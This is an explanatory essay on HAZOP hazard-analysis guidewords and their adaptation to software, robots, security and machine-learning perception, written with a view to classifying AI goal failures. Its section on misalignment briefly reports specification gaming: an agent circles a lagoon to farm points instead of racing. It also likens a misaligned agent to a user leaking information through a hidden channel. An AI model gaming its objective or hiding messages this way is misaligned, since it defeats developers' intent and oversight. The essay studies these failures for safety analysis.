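# HAZOP guidewords as a way to generate categories of AI goal and behaviour failure

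## What is a HAZOP study, and what do guidewords do?

In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, a team of specialists looks for hazards in a design by going through it one part at a time and considering how the system could depart from what its designers intended. The team uses a short list of prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than", and combines each with a feature of the part, such as flow or pressure, to get "no flow", "more pressure" or "reverse flow". For every combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

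Chemical engineers devised the method for plants made of pipes and vessels. Taylor, in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, describes its rise from a tentative approach in the early 1970s to almost universal acceptance. It has also spread to other fields. The international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), lists software as an application of the method and gives the clauses of a contract as an example of something a team could examine. The guidewords don't refer to liquids, so in principle a team could also apply them to an AI system's goal.

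### Origins in the chemical industry

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s. ICI was scaling up its plants quickly, and some started badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that the company abandoned within six months of start-up.

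ICI already had a technique called critical examination, which its staff used to question management decisions. Flavell-While recounts in *Trevor Kletz* how Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. Gee's team worked three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. At first the team looked for alternatives to each feature of the design. Later it looked for deviations instead, as HAZOP teams still do.

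*Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, by Haugen and Rausand, dates the start of HAZOP to 1963, while Crawley dates it to 1964. However, Crawley counts the method's birthday from 1968, when Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the fully developed version on a boiler plant.

H. G. Lawley published the first paper on HAZOP in 1974. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists later guides, including one by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI in 1976 and one by the Chemical Industries Association in 1977. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* dates HAZOP's wider use from the June 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) notes that ICI shared its safety methods freely with the rest of the industry. The Institution of Chemical Engineers started a one-week safety course in 1974 that included HAZOP, and the course filled up.

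Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser from 1968 to 1982, turned the notes from these courses into a book in 1983. By his own account, he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in HAZOP when it was invented, and became an enthusiastic advocate later, though some people credit him with inventing it. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) made the practice an international standard, IEC 61882, and a 2016 edition replaced the 2001 one.

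### The assumption about design intent

HAZOP is based on the assumption that hazards arise when a system departs from its design intent. IEC defines design intent as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies so that the item meets its requirements. A deviation is a departure from that range.

The result of a study therefore depends on how well the intent is stated. IEC treats verifying the design intent as outside the study, although the study leader should make sure the statement is accurate enough to proceed. The consultancy Primatech warns that many teams pick items from a checklist instead of working out what each part is for, and probably miss scenarios as a result. Even with an accurate statement of intent, the team will find no deviation in a system that harms people while doing exactly what its designers wanted.

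### One study, step by step

According to Primatech, a typical team has three to eight members, with a leader trained in the method and people who know the design, the operation, the maintenance and the control systems. Haugen and Rausand add that the leader should have no responsibility for the process under review. A secretary fills in a worksheet during the discussion.

1. **Choose a node.** A node is the part of the system under review at a given moment. On a plant it is usually a length of pipe or a vessel, but it can also be a step in a procedure.
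2. **State its design intent.** The team writes down what the node is supposed to do, with numbers where it has them.
3. **Pick an attribute.** An attribute is a property of the node that matters to the intent, such as flow, temperature or timing. Process engineers usually call it a parameter.
4. **Apply a guideword.** "No" and "flow" together give the candidate deviation "no flow".
5. **Decide whether the combination means anything.** If it does, the team words it as a concrete event. If it does not, the team drops it.
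6. **Record causes and consequences.** One deviation can have several causes, and one cause can have several consequences.
7. **Record safeguards.** These are the existing features that make the deviation rarer or its effects milder. Haugen and Rausand distinguish safeguards that detect a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating, or relieve the process of it, as a pressure valve does.
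8. **Record actions.** Where the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends a change and names somebody to follow it up.

The team then works through the remaining guidewords before moving to the next attribute, and through the remaining attributes before moving to the next node. It can also apply one guideword to every attribute before taking the next guideword. IEC expects both orders to give the same results in principle. Primatech estimates that a simple node takes two hours and a complex one takes four to six hours or more.

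Pairing every guideword with every attribute of a node gives a grid in which each cell is a candidate deviation. Many cells stay empty. Crawley prints a grid for part of an oil-drilling operation, with 15 attributes and seven guidewords, in which only 39 of the 105 cells are filled. The study leader normally marks the useful cells in advance. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s tended to apply every guideword to every attribute, even when the combination was meaningless, and grew so used to this that they objected when a leader left a combination out for good reason.

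Step 5 takes the most judgement. "As well as flow" has no obvious meaning, so Primatech advises the team to ask what else could happen while the liquid flows. One answer is a chemical reaction, because some liquids polymerise as they move and block the pipe. Foaming is another, so one cell can hold two deviations. The same deviation can also appear in more than one cell, since "other than flow" can lead to the chemical reaction too. The number of filled cells is therefore a poor measure of how many separate hazards a team has found.

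Beginners also tend to confuse deviations with their causes. Lihoutech gives the example of a cooling system, where a loss of water circulation is a deviation and pump failure is a cause of it. A team that writes "pump failure" in the deviation column may stop at that one cause, when writing "no flow" would have required it to ask what else could stop the water.

### The eleven guidewords

IEC gives seven basic guidewords and four more for time and order. It presents them as examples, and a team may add others, but only before the examination starts. The table groups the eleven by the kind of departure each one names, with illustrative plant examples.

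| Group | Guideword | Meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No | None of the intention happens | No liquid flows |
| Amount | More | A quantity is greater than intended | The pressure is too high |
| Amount | Less | A quantity is smaller than intended | The flow is too weak |
| Composition | As well as | The whole intention happens, and something else too | The right liquid arrives with a contaminant |
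| Composition | Part of | Only some of the intention happens | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
| Composition | Reverse | The logical opposite happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| Composition | Other than | Something quite different replaces the intention | The wrong liquid arrives |
| Time | Early | The event comes too soon by the clock | A valve opens ten minutes ahead of schedule |
| Time | Late | The event comes too late by the clock | A valve opens ten minutes behind schedule |
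| Order | Before | A step comes ahead of one that it should follow | Heating starts before the vessel is full |
| Order | After | A step comes behind one that it should precede | Stirring starts after the reaction |

"Composition" here means what an activity consists of, and "reverse" fits the label only loosely.

Some guidewords are easy to confuse. According to Primatech, "no" means that none of the intention happens and nothing happens in its place, while "other than" means that something different happens instead. "As well as" means that all of the intention happens along with something extra, while "part of" means that only some of it happens. "Late" refers to time and "after" to the order of steps, so a step can be late and still come in the right order.

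A guideword names a type of departure from the design intent, and the team has to think of the specific event. In 2001 the IEC described deviations as "triggering devices" for the team's imagination. Crawley thinks that just reading out a guideword and parameter, such as "no flow", is not enough to trigger it, and that a leader gets more out of a team by asking what would happen if a certain pump tripped.

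Primatech claims that any conceivable deviation can be produced by applying a standard guideword to some attribute. This is true in a sense, but largely because "other than" covers nearly anything that goes wrong. Even if a guideword covers a deviation in principle, that is no use until someone thinks of the deviation. IEC states the condition more carefully, saying that the attributes must cover every aspect of the design intent and the guidewords must cover every possible deviation.

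### Example: cooling water to a reactor

Suppose a reactor holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel to carry the heat away. The node is the cooling-water line, including the jacket. Its design intent is to pass 20 cubic metres of clean water an hour through the jacket, at no more than 20°C on entry, from before the first reactant enters the vessel until the batch is cool.

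The worksheet below is an invented example, but several of its causes appear in Haugen and Rausand's lists of typical causes.

| Guideword and attribute | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No + flow | No water passes through the jacket | Pump failure, blockage, burst pipe, a valve shut in error | The reactor heats up, the reaction speeds up and may run away | Low-flow alarm; a high-temperature trip that stops the feed; relief valve | Check that the trip does not share a power supply with the pump |
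| Less + flow | Water passes, but too little | Scale in the pipe, a half-open valve | The reactor overheats slowly at the peak of the reaction | Low-flow alarm | Set the alarm by the flow needed at the peak |
| More + temperature | The water arrives too warm | Hot weather, a fault in the cooling tower | The jacket removes too little heat although the flow looks normal | High-temperature trip on the reactor | Fit a thermometer to the supply line |
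| As well as + composition | The water carries reactor contents | Corrosion of the jacket wall | Chemicals spread through the site's water circuit | Monthly water samples | Fit a continuous monitor to the return line |
| After + start of flow | Cooling starts after the first reactant enters | The operator takes the steps in the wrong order | Heat builds up before any cooling | Written procedure | Fit an interlock that keeps the feed valve shut until water flows |

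The combination "no temperature" does not appear. Water always has a temperature, so the team drops the cell as meaningless. Primatech uses the same pair as its example of a meaningless combination. "Reverse flow" does have a clear meaning, that water runs through the jacket the wrong way, but the jacket would still cool the reactor. The team might judge this a minor operating problem, note it and move on.

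A pump failure is an obvious way for reactor cooling to fail. The warm-water row is easier to overlook, because every instrument on the line measures flow and the flow is normal. The main reason to go through the grid cell by cell is to find rows like this.

### Misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, usually through software tools. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It differs from incompetence because a misaligned agent can be very good at what it does.

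One form is specification gaming, in which the system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. Where the objective is a reward, a number that the system learns to maximise during training, researchers also call this reward hacking. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

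The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct, but the system learns a wrong goal because both lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded only finishing the race, and every training course had bent to the left. An agent could have learned to follow the left bank. It would have won every training race, and the fault would have appeared only on a course that bent to the right.

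The boat race also shows why a HAZOP study of a goal would be difficult. At step 2 the team has to write down a design intent. The boat in the lagoon deviated badly if the team writes "finish the race quickly, ahead of the others", but not at all if it writes "score as many points as possible", so the guidewords can help identify the failure only under the first intent. This problem hardly arises for a cooling-water line, since the designer can put the intended flow on the drawing as a number. Developers of AI systems often cannot write down everything they want, and OpenAI makes this point about reward functions in general, saying that people fall back on imperfect measures that are easy to take.

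It is therefore an open question whether guidewords made for pipes can generate categories of failure for goals. Combining guidewords with attributes of a goal will always produce phrases, but the method succeeds only if those phrases describe distinct ways for an AI agent to go wrong, including some that specialists would not have listed without the guidewords.

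## How were guidewords adapted to software and robots?

For a pipe, HAZOP applies a guideword such as "more" to a physical attribute such as flow or pressure. Software has no flow or pressure, so analysts kept the idea of guidewords but applied it to the data that passes between parts of a program, the services that one part provides to another, or the messages that a machine and its user exchange.

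The same guideword can have several meanings. Applied to a message, "more" can mean that the sender sends it too often, sends it to too many recipients, or puts too high a number in it. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists these as three separate deviations. The British Ministry of Defence's standard for HAZOP studies of programmable electronics, *DEFSTAN 00-58 PT2* (2000), deals first with attributes and then with guidewords, followed by a separate clause on how to interpret their combinations.

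In *Software Deviation Analysis*, Reese and Leveson tried to reduce the team's work by putting guidewords and deviations into an automated procedure. They did this because they found that standard safety techniques often fail when computers control a plant. Most adaptations still rely on people to interpret the guidewords, and differ mainly in how much help they give with this.

### SHARD: prompts based on how a service can fail

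David Pumfrey developed Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) at the University of York. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) presents it as a variant of HAZOP for finding potentially hazardous behaviour in software. The analyst asks how each data flow in a design could go wrong. The prompts usually given for SHARD are omission, commission, early, late and wrong value.

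These prompts reflect research on how computer systems fail, which Pumfrey surveys before he introduces the method. The approach is to look at a service from the position of whatever depends on it. The service may be missing, provided when it isn't wanted, provided at the wrong time, or wrong in content. The table applies the five prompts to one of Pumfrey's example systems, a vehicle speed sensor that supplies data to a gearbox controller. The deviations are invented.

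| Type of failure | Prompt | Deviation | Nearest standard guideword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Omission | The controller receives no speed reading | No |
| Provision | Commission | The controller receives a reading when none is due | As well as |
| Timing | Early | The reading arrives before the controller is ready for it | Early |
| Timing | Late | The reading arrives after the controller has chosen a gear | Late |
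| Value | Wrong value | The reading is 30 km/h when the car is doing 90 | More, less, other than |

There is an argument that prompts of this kind cover every possible failure. If the right data arrives exactly when it should, and nothing arrives when it should not, the receiver has everything the design specified. Any failure of the service must therefore fall under at least one of the five prompts.

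However, this is partly because "wrong value" is so broad. The breadth hardly matters for a speed reading, since a wrong speed is either too high or too low and the analyst can consider both in a minute. But "wrong value", much like "other than", barely narrows down how a paragraph of text or a plan of action could be wrong.

Pumfrey also sets out nine general principles for techniques used in safety analysis of computer systems, some of which apply directly to the choice of prompts. A technique should be as simple as possible and use concepts that engineers already know. It should also guide analysts without constraining them unnecessarily. These aims can conflict, because a prompt that gives firm guidance also directs attention away from whatever it leaves out.

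Another principle is that an analysis must consider hardware as well as software. SHARD's prompts concern what passes along the flows in a design, but two programs can also affect each other through a shared processor or memory. Pumfrey developed a second technique, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis, for the interactions between software and the hardware that runs it. A team applies prompts only to the parts of the system it has chosen as nodes, so even a good set doesn't help with the other parts.

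Pumfrey evaluated SHARD, his own method, through a series of large case studies and industrial trials. In the second of four main case studies, he compared its results with those of earlier analyses, then revised its working practices and technical approach. He revised the guidewords in connection with the third. Developing and testing a method together is a reasonable way to make it usable, but the results are weaker evidence than a comparison by outsiders would be.

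### HAZOP-UML: guidewords for robots that work with people

Guiochet and his colleagues at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, wanted a method for robots that touch people or work next to them. They thought choosing the attributes was the hardest step in a HAZOP study, and they took the attributes from diagrams that the robot's developers would draw anyway. These diagrams use the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation in software engineering.

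HAZOP-UML mainly uses two types of diagram. A use case describes one of the robot's tasks, such as helping a patient stand up, and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages the person and the robot exchange during the task. A message can be physical, such as a pull on a handle.

For each type of diagram, Guiochet wrote a table of guidewords with a ready-made interpretation of each. Six guidewords apply to a condition. "No", for example, means that the robot does not evaluate the condition, and "other than" means that it treats a false condition as true or a true one as false. A message has five attributes, including its order, its timing and the values it carries, and pairing these attributes with guidewords gives 29 combinations.

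One example is the MIRAS robot, a motorised walking frame for elderly patients. Its task of helping a patient to stand has nine conditions, and applying six guidewords to each gives 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the battery holds enough charge to lift the patient and to help them sit down again afterwards. With "no", the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway, so it may stop halfway and the patient may fall. The analyst recommended working out the worst-case power consumption in advance and using the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. With "other than", the battery has enough charge but the robot registers too little, so it refuses to start. The analyst expected this to confuse the patient but saw no danger in it.

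Guiochet reports results for three robots, each studied by a different analyst. The table adds together the deviations for use cases and messages.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Mobile arm that works with people in factories | Walking frame for elderly patients | Mobile arm that moves boxes of parts in a factory |
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
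| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations given a concrete interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Of these, deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Guiochet did not find the explosion in combinations that people often worry about with HAZOP, and each study took less than half a month of one person's work. This may be because the number of deviations grows in proportion to the number of elements in the diagrams. In SAPHARI, 54 conditions gave 324 deviations, or six for each, and 122 messages gave 2,196, or 18 for each. Doubling the size of the diagrams would therefore only double the work, as long as the diagrams stay coarse. Guiochet deliberately left out detail that would have multiplied the combinations.

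The SAPHARI analyst interpreted only 6 per cent of the deviations concretely, compared with 45 per cent for PHRIENDS, yet produced the longest list of hazards. The projects had different analysts as well as different robots, and Guiochet notes that analysts can interpret the same guideword differently.

Some guidewords also produced far more interpretations than others. In the PHRIENDS study, applying "no" to the order of messages led to an interpretation in 75 of 91 cases, while "more than" did so in only seven. The analyst never used "less than" or "part of" for that attribute, but Guiochet kept both in the list because they might suit another robot.

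### Did the robot study find anything new?

In the MIRAS project, a safety analyst and robotics experts held a workshop to list hazards without the HAZOP-UML tables. They identified six of the 16 hazards on the final list, while the guideword study found all 16. One hazard the workshop missed, which Guiochet considers highly relevant, was that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

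This result is encouraging, but the guidewords may not fully explain it. The analyst who applied them also had diagrams of every way people would use the robot, and Guiochet says this modelling improved the analysis significantly. Someone reading the same diagrams without guidewords might also have noticed the medical staff. A fair test would give analysts with and without guidewords the same diagrams and the same amount of time.

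The 16 hazards are also broad. A fall caused by the robot came up 51 times in the analysis of conditions and 37 times in the analysis of messages. Guiochet does not regard this repetition as a problem, because the aim is to list hazards and it does not matter which guideword led to each. That is sensible for someone building a walking frame, but the repetition matters more when judging whether guidewords generate new categories of failure, because these 88 deviations amount to one category of harm.

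The length of the list also depends on how finely the analyst divides the hazards. Guiochet counts falls caused by the robot separately from other falls because the remedies differ. He says that wording the hazards takes considerable expertise. For MIRAS he also tried a third type of diagram, which shows the robot's modes of operation and the transitions between them. Analysing it produced useful recommendations and 215 more deviations, but no new hazards.

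### Deviations that somebody wants

Winther, Johnsen and Gran (2001), in *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs*, adapted the method from accidents to security threats. Their main change was a new set of guidewords and attributes, which let a team cover security within an ordinary hazard analysis. Biernath, Dürrwang and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology for a combined Safety and Security Analysis based on Classic HAZOPs*, later proposed examining accidents and attacks together in chemical plants, because the plants now depend on networked computers.

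A team should read its worksheet differently when a failure could be deliberate. Suppose a pump and its alarm each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both occur on the same day about once in a million days, and the team may reasonably accept the risk. But an attacker who can reach both will disable the alarm first and then the pump. The attacker can also choose the worst moment, or misuse a safeguard, for instance by repeatedly triggering an emergency stop to halt production. So besides recording that a pump can stop, the team needs to ask whether someone could want it to stop and what else that person could do.

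*Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases* (Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack, 2004) applied guidewords to use cases, as Guiochet later did, but also applied them to two attributes of each user, intent and capability. "More" applied to intent can mean that a customer repeats an action many times or does it several times at once. In an electronic cash system, for example, someone might make a second withdrawal before the central database has processed the first, and so exceed the limit. "Other than" can mean that someone uses a facility for a purpose its designers did not intend. "More" applied to capability means that a user can achieve more than the designers intended.

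In one example, a user follows every security rule and takes part in an exchange that looks innocent, but its real purpose is to pass information to someone through a hidden channel. A team that studied only the messages could find no deviation in their content, order or timing. It would notice the problem only if it asked about intent.

A misaligned AI agent is more like this user than like a broken pump, because each of its steps may look correct. But the comparison is limited, because the users in this method are outside the system and the designers can restrict what they can access. With an AI agent, the intent belongs to the system under review.

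Srivatanakul and colleagues tried their method on a simple online shop with four use cases, including ordering goods and changing a password. They describe the work as slow and tedious, and the results as very repetitive. The three of them together covered more than one of them had in a first attempt alone. In Guiochet's method, by contrast, a single analyst can do most of the work and have experts check it afterwards, because the experts have already put their knowledge into the diagrams.

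### Abstract or concrete prompts

Srivatanakul and colleagues say that Winther and his co-authors' guidewords are too restricted to bring out analysts' creativity. They prefer to keep the general guidewords and reinterpret them for each element. But they admit that "other than", applied to an action, could cover a huge number of possibilities, and they leave the analyst to decide where to stop.

Anyone who adapts HAZOP to a new field has to choose between a small set of abstract prompts and a long list of concrete ones. With abstract prompts, the team has to work out what each one means, and a weak team may work out very little. Concrete prompts are easier to use, but whoever wrote the list has already decided what can go wrong.

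*CyHAZOP*, a cyber security method from the consultancy Risktec, uses fairly concrete guidewords. They are types of equipment, such as "Control Server", and the parameters can be stages of an attack, such as "Initial Access". Almost anyone in the field can understand "Control Server – Initial Access" without interpretation. But the list doesn't help analysts think of types of equipment that are not on it, or of harm that does not follow the usual stages of an attack.

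HAZOP-UML is in between, since it keeps the abstract guidewords but supplies a written interpretation for each. SHARD has fewer prompts than the international standard, but they are fairly concrete because they assume that the thing under review delivers something identifiable at a particular time. That assumption holds for a speed sensor but less clearly for a goal, which may have no moment of delivery and no single correct value.

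Guiochet points out that no systematic method exists for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it. For robots and online shops, that person can at least start from an agreed description of the parts and from decades of known accidents and attacks. Developers of AI agents have not agreed on how to describe the parts of a goal. A concrete list for goals would therefore contain mostly failures that its writers already had in mind, while a team using an abstract list would have to discover most failures itself.

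## What changed when guidewords were applied to machine learning?

Hand-written software has a specification, at least in principle, and a team can measure deviations against it. In machine learning, developers collect examples, often labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rules the model ends up following, which Molloy and McDermid (2022) describe in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* as a challenge for classical safety engineering. A team can still state what a camera system is for, such as detecting pedestrians, but not what each number inside the model is meant to do.

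Adapting HAZOP to machine learning changed both the nodes and the guidewords. The adapted version extends the nodes to the data and the training, so a team can trace failures it would otherwise have to leave unexplained. The new guidewords are harder to justify, because several are names for failures that specialists already knew about.

### Nodes in the data, the training and the model

In 2022 Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, proposed a method called HILLS. It divides a system into three levels and runs a separate study on each:

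- The system level covers what an ordinary HAZOP study would, such as the user, the hardware and the transmission of data.
- The development lifecycle level covers the steps by which people make and deploy the model, including collecting data, labelling it and choosing the settings for training.
- The inner level covers the model itself. In a small model each layer of the network is a node, and in a larger one a node is a block of several layers.

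The example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock and steers itself in without a pilot. An object-detection model called YOLO processes the images, and the vehicle plans its path from the result. At the system level, one deviation is "no action". If camera data stops arriving and the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it off course, possibly into an unsafe area. Acoustic guidance could serve as a backup. The vehicle might also hit an obstacle because the model misclassified it, but the system-level analysis doesn't explain why a model would make that mistake.

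Analysing the lifecycle can show why a model misclassifies an obstacle. For the labelling node, Qi and colleagues record the deviation "wrong label", caused by a person making a mistake while marking up the images. The consequence is "low prediction accuracy". They call this a latent hazard because an inaccurate model harms nobody until a vehicle acts on its output. They suggest checking the labels and requiring a minimum accuracy for critical objects. In the full chain, a labelling mistake produces an inaccurate model, which misclassifies an obstacle, which leads to a collision. A team that studied only the finished vehicle would have traced the collision back no further than the misclassification.

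This is a real gain, but "wrong label" is a coarse description, because the worksheet uses the same entry for random and systematic mistakes. A few random mistakes often do little harm to a model. Labelling every picture of a dock in murky water as open sea is much worse, because the model will learn that as a rule.

The inner level is less convincing because no designer decided what a particular layer should extract. The team has no design intent to compare the layer with, so it can only reason backwards from bad outputs. For example, one row lists the deviation "imprecise extracting", the consequence "wrong outputs", the cause "less layers" and the remedy "using deeper layers". HILLS lets a team stop before this level if it has dealt with all the hazards at the higher levels.

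The three studies also have to connect, so Qi and colleagues link them through shared guidewords. For example, "no action" at one level prompts the team to ask about "no localisation" at another. They admit that choosing guidewords is "arguably a quite subjective activity", since experts may use different words for the same cause. Their method links the levels only when the words are identical, and they leave the other cases to future work.

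A paper by Carter, Chan and colleagues in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), concerned with certifying aircraft software, proposes a hazard analysis of the training data alone. Most existing checks count the examples of each thing in a data set, whereas here analysts consider what harm could follow if some were missing. They do this before anyone collects the data, so the collectors can prioritise what matters most for safety. Developers can fill any remaining gap with synthetic data or add a requirement elsewhere in the system, and they should tell the certification authority about any gap they cannot close.

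Carter and his co-authors base their proposal on failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways a component can fail and works up to the effects. They introduce no guidewords of their own, and their only worked table comes from an earlier HAZOP study of computer vision. Their contribution is to treat the data set itself as something that can be hazardous.

### Fitting the standard guidewords to a road scene

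Molloy and McDermid studied perception in road vehicles, meaning the sensors and models that build the car's picture of its surroundings. The car's decision-making system has to treat this picture as true because it has nothing else to check it against. A decision that would be correct if the picture were accurate can therefore be dangerous when the picture is badly wrong.

They considered the prompts of SHARD, a software method from York, but thought these suited simple values better than camera images. So they returned to the eleven standard guidewords and checked whether each meant anything for a scene. They kept nine and dropped "before" and "after", because what matters is whether an object is in the picture, not the order in which the system noticed it. They kept "reverse" but redefined it as a change of sign, as when the system registers a pedestrian as walking towards the car when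 the pedestrian is walking away.

They added one word, "intermittent", because of their experience with malfunctions. The table shows how they matched guidewords to real incidents.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system misses something relevant | A detector overlooks pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
| More | It finds more things than are relevant | An aircraft taxiing system picks up joins in the concrete as well as painted lines |
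| As well as | It finds something that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Other than | It puts something in the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Late | It identifies something too late to act safely | An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, identifies a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
| Intermittent | It finds something, loses it and finds it again, or keeps changing its class | The same car repeatedly reclassifies the pedestrian before the crash |

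The Tempe crash, which killed Elaine Herzberg, also shows why analysts cannot judge a deviation on its own. Each time the Uber software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes, although she was crossing the road. The changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept that record.

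Molloy and McDermid chose their guidewords after all these incidents had happened, so the table shows that the words can sort known failures but not that they can predict new ones. The words also overlap, since "no" and "part of" both mean that the system misses something that is there. Molloy and McDermid accept that they might eventually reduce five of their guidewords to false positives and false negatives, although "more" and "less" may remain useful for counting errors.

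### What the road-vehicle study found

Molloy and McDermid then applied their guidewords to lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They chose ten parameters, such as lane curvature and the distance to the next vehicle, and recorded 46 deviations. They considered each deviation separately for motorways, other main roads and towns.

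One deviation, produced by the guideword "less", is that the car underestimates how sharply the road ahead curves. A car going round a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, which a United Nations regulation limits to 3 m/s² in normal operation. If the true radius is 300 metres, the car should go no faster than 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. If the model reports a radius of 400 metres, the car's calculated limit rises to about 125 km/h, and at that speed its real sideways acceleration is 4 m/s². According to the worksheet, the car will probably drift into other lanes or leave the road. With the guideword "more", the car overestimates the curve and slows down too much, and other drivers cut in or overtake in frustration.

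"Intermittent" was useful at least for filling cells, since it and "no" were the only guidewords that produced a deviation for all ten parameters. "Early" and "late" produced none for these two functions, even though the paper's own example of "late" is the Tempe crash.

Applied to the distance to the vehicle ahead, "reverse" means a negative distance, which a forward-facing sensor cannot measure. A team analysing a chemical plant would drop such a combination as meaningless, but software can output a physically impossible value, so Molloy and McDermid turned the combination into a requirement that the car detect and reject such readings. They say they had previously analysed a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

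The study contains less about machine learning than its subject suggests. The lane-centring worksheet lists "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause of all 26 deviations. This is the model's error, and the worksheet covers its consequences in some detail but not why a model would make it.

Guidewords also don't prevent a team from making mistakes in its reasoning. The worksheet for emergency braking seems to have two effects reversed. It lists braking too early as the result of overestimating distance and braking too late as the result of underestimating it, but a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle will brake late. The equivalent rows in the cruise-control worksheet are correct.

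Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that their findings are obvious and that competent designers would have caught the problems anyway. They reply that the incidents show such problems do reach vehicles on the road. This is a fair answer to the charge that the work is unnecessary, but it does not show that a team using guidewords would have caught the problems before the vehicles went on sale. Molloy and McDermid were still looking for opportunities to validate the method.

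### New guidewords for space, time and quantity

Carter and his co-authors borrowed their table from *CV-HAZOP*, a 2015 study in which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues used guidewords to list what can make an image hard for a computer to interpret. Their nodes follow the path of light from its source through air or water to an object, then through the camera to the algorithm. They kept all the standard guidewords and added others for space and time, such as "where else", "close", "faster" and "spatial periodic".

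None of these additions describes a failure. "Spatial periodic" only means that something repeats regularly in space, so the team has to work out why that might matter. Applying it to the positions of objects revealed the hazard that an algorithm might confuse similar objects in a regular pattern, such as fence posts.

The study had 52 parameters and 17 guidewords or pairs of guidewords, which gives 884 combinations. Some combinations had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

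Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards affected performance, which is rare in this field. They tested six algorithms for stereo matching, which estimates depth by comparing two pictures of the same scene. Experts marked the areas of the test images that contained a hazard from the list, such as a surface with no texture. The error rate in these areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the data set. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. Zendel (2017) later confirmed with nine algorithms, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

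This is good evidence that the hazards are real, but weaker evidence that guidewords were needed to find them. An expert in stereo matching already knows that a blank wall is hard to match, and the researchers did not compare their list with one that experts had written without guidewords. They also tested stereo-matching algorithms rather than learned models.

Existing test data covered little of the list, which is better evidence that the list goes beyond common practice. The experts judged 289 entries relevant to stereo matching. Of three popular data sets, the one with the most hazards contained 76 of these entries. None of the three contained many effects from several light sources interacting. The data sets' makers may have known about these effects and not tried to include them, but anyone who relied on these images to show that an algorithm was safe would have left most of the list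 untested.

Other added guidewords are equally neutral. For example, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) added "insufficient" to its guidance on data safety, leaving the team to identify what there is too little of. In a later edition, SCSC lists machine learning and large language models among the topics it plans to develop further.

### Guidewords that name a known failure

Chambers (2025) takes a different approach in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*. He works for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the paper does not necessarily reflect its policy. His example is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials and parts around a factory, using cameras and laser sensors to avoid people and equipment. The table shows the five rows of his worksheet, with the standard guideword closest to each of his.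 The illustrations in the last column are not from Chambers.

| Parameter | Chambers's guideword | Deviation | Nearest standard guideword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Other than |
| Training data quality | Bias amplification | It is worse at detecting some objects, such as dark ones | Part of |
| Model confidence | Overconfidence | It is too sure of clearing an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre | More |
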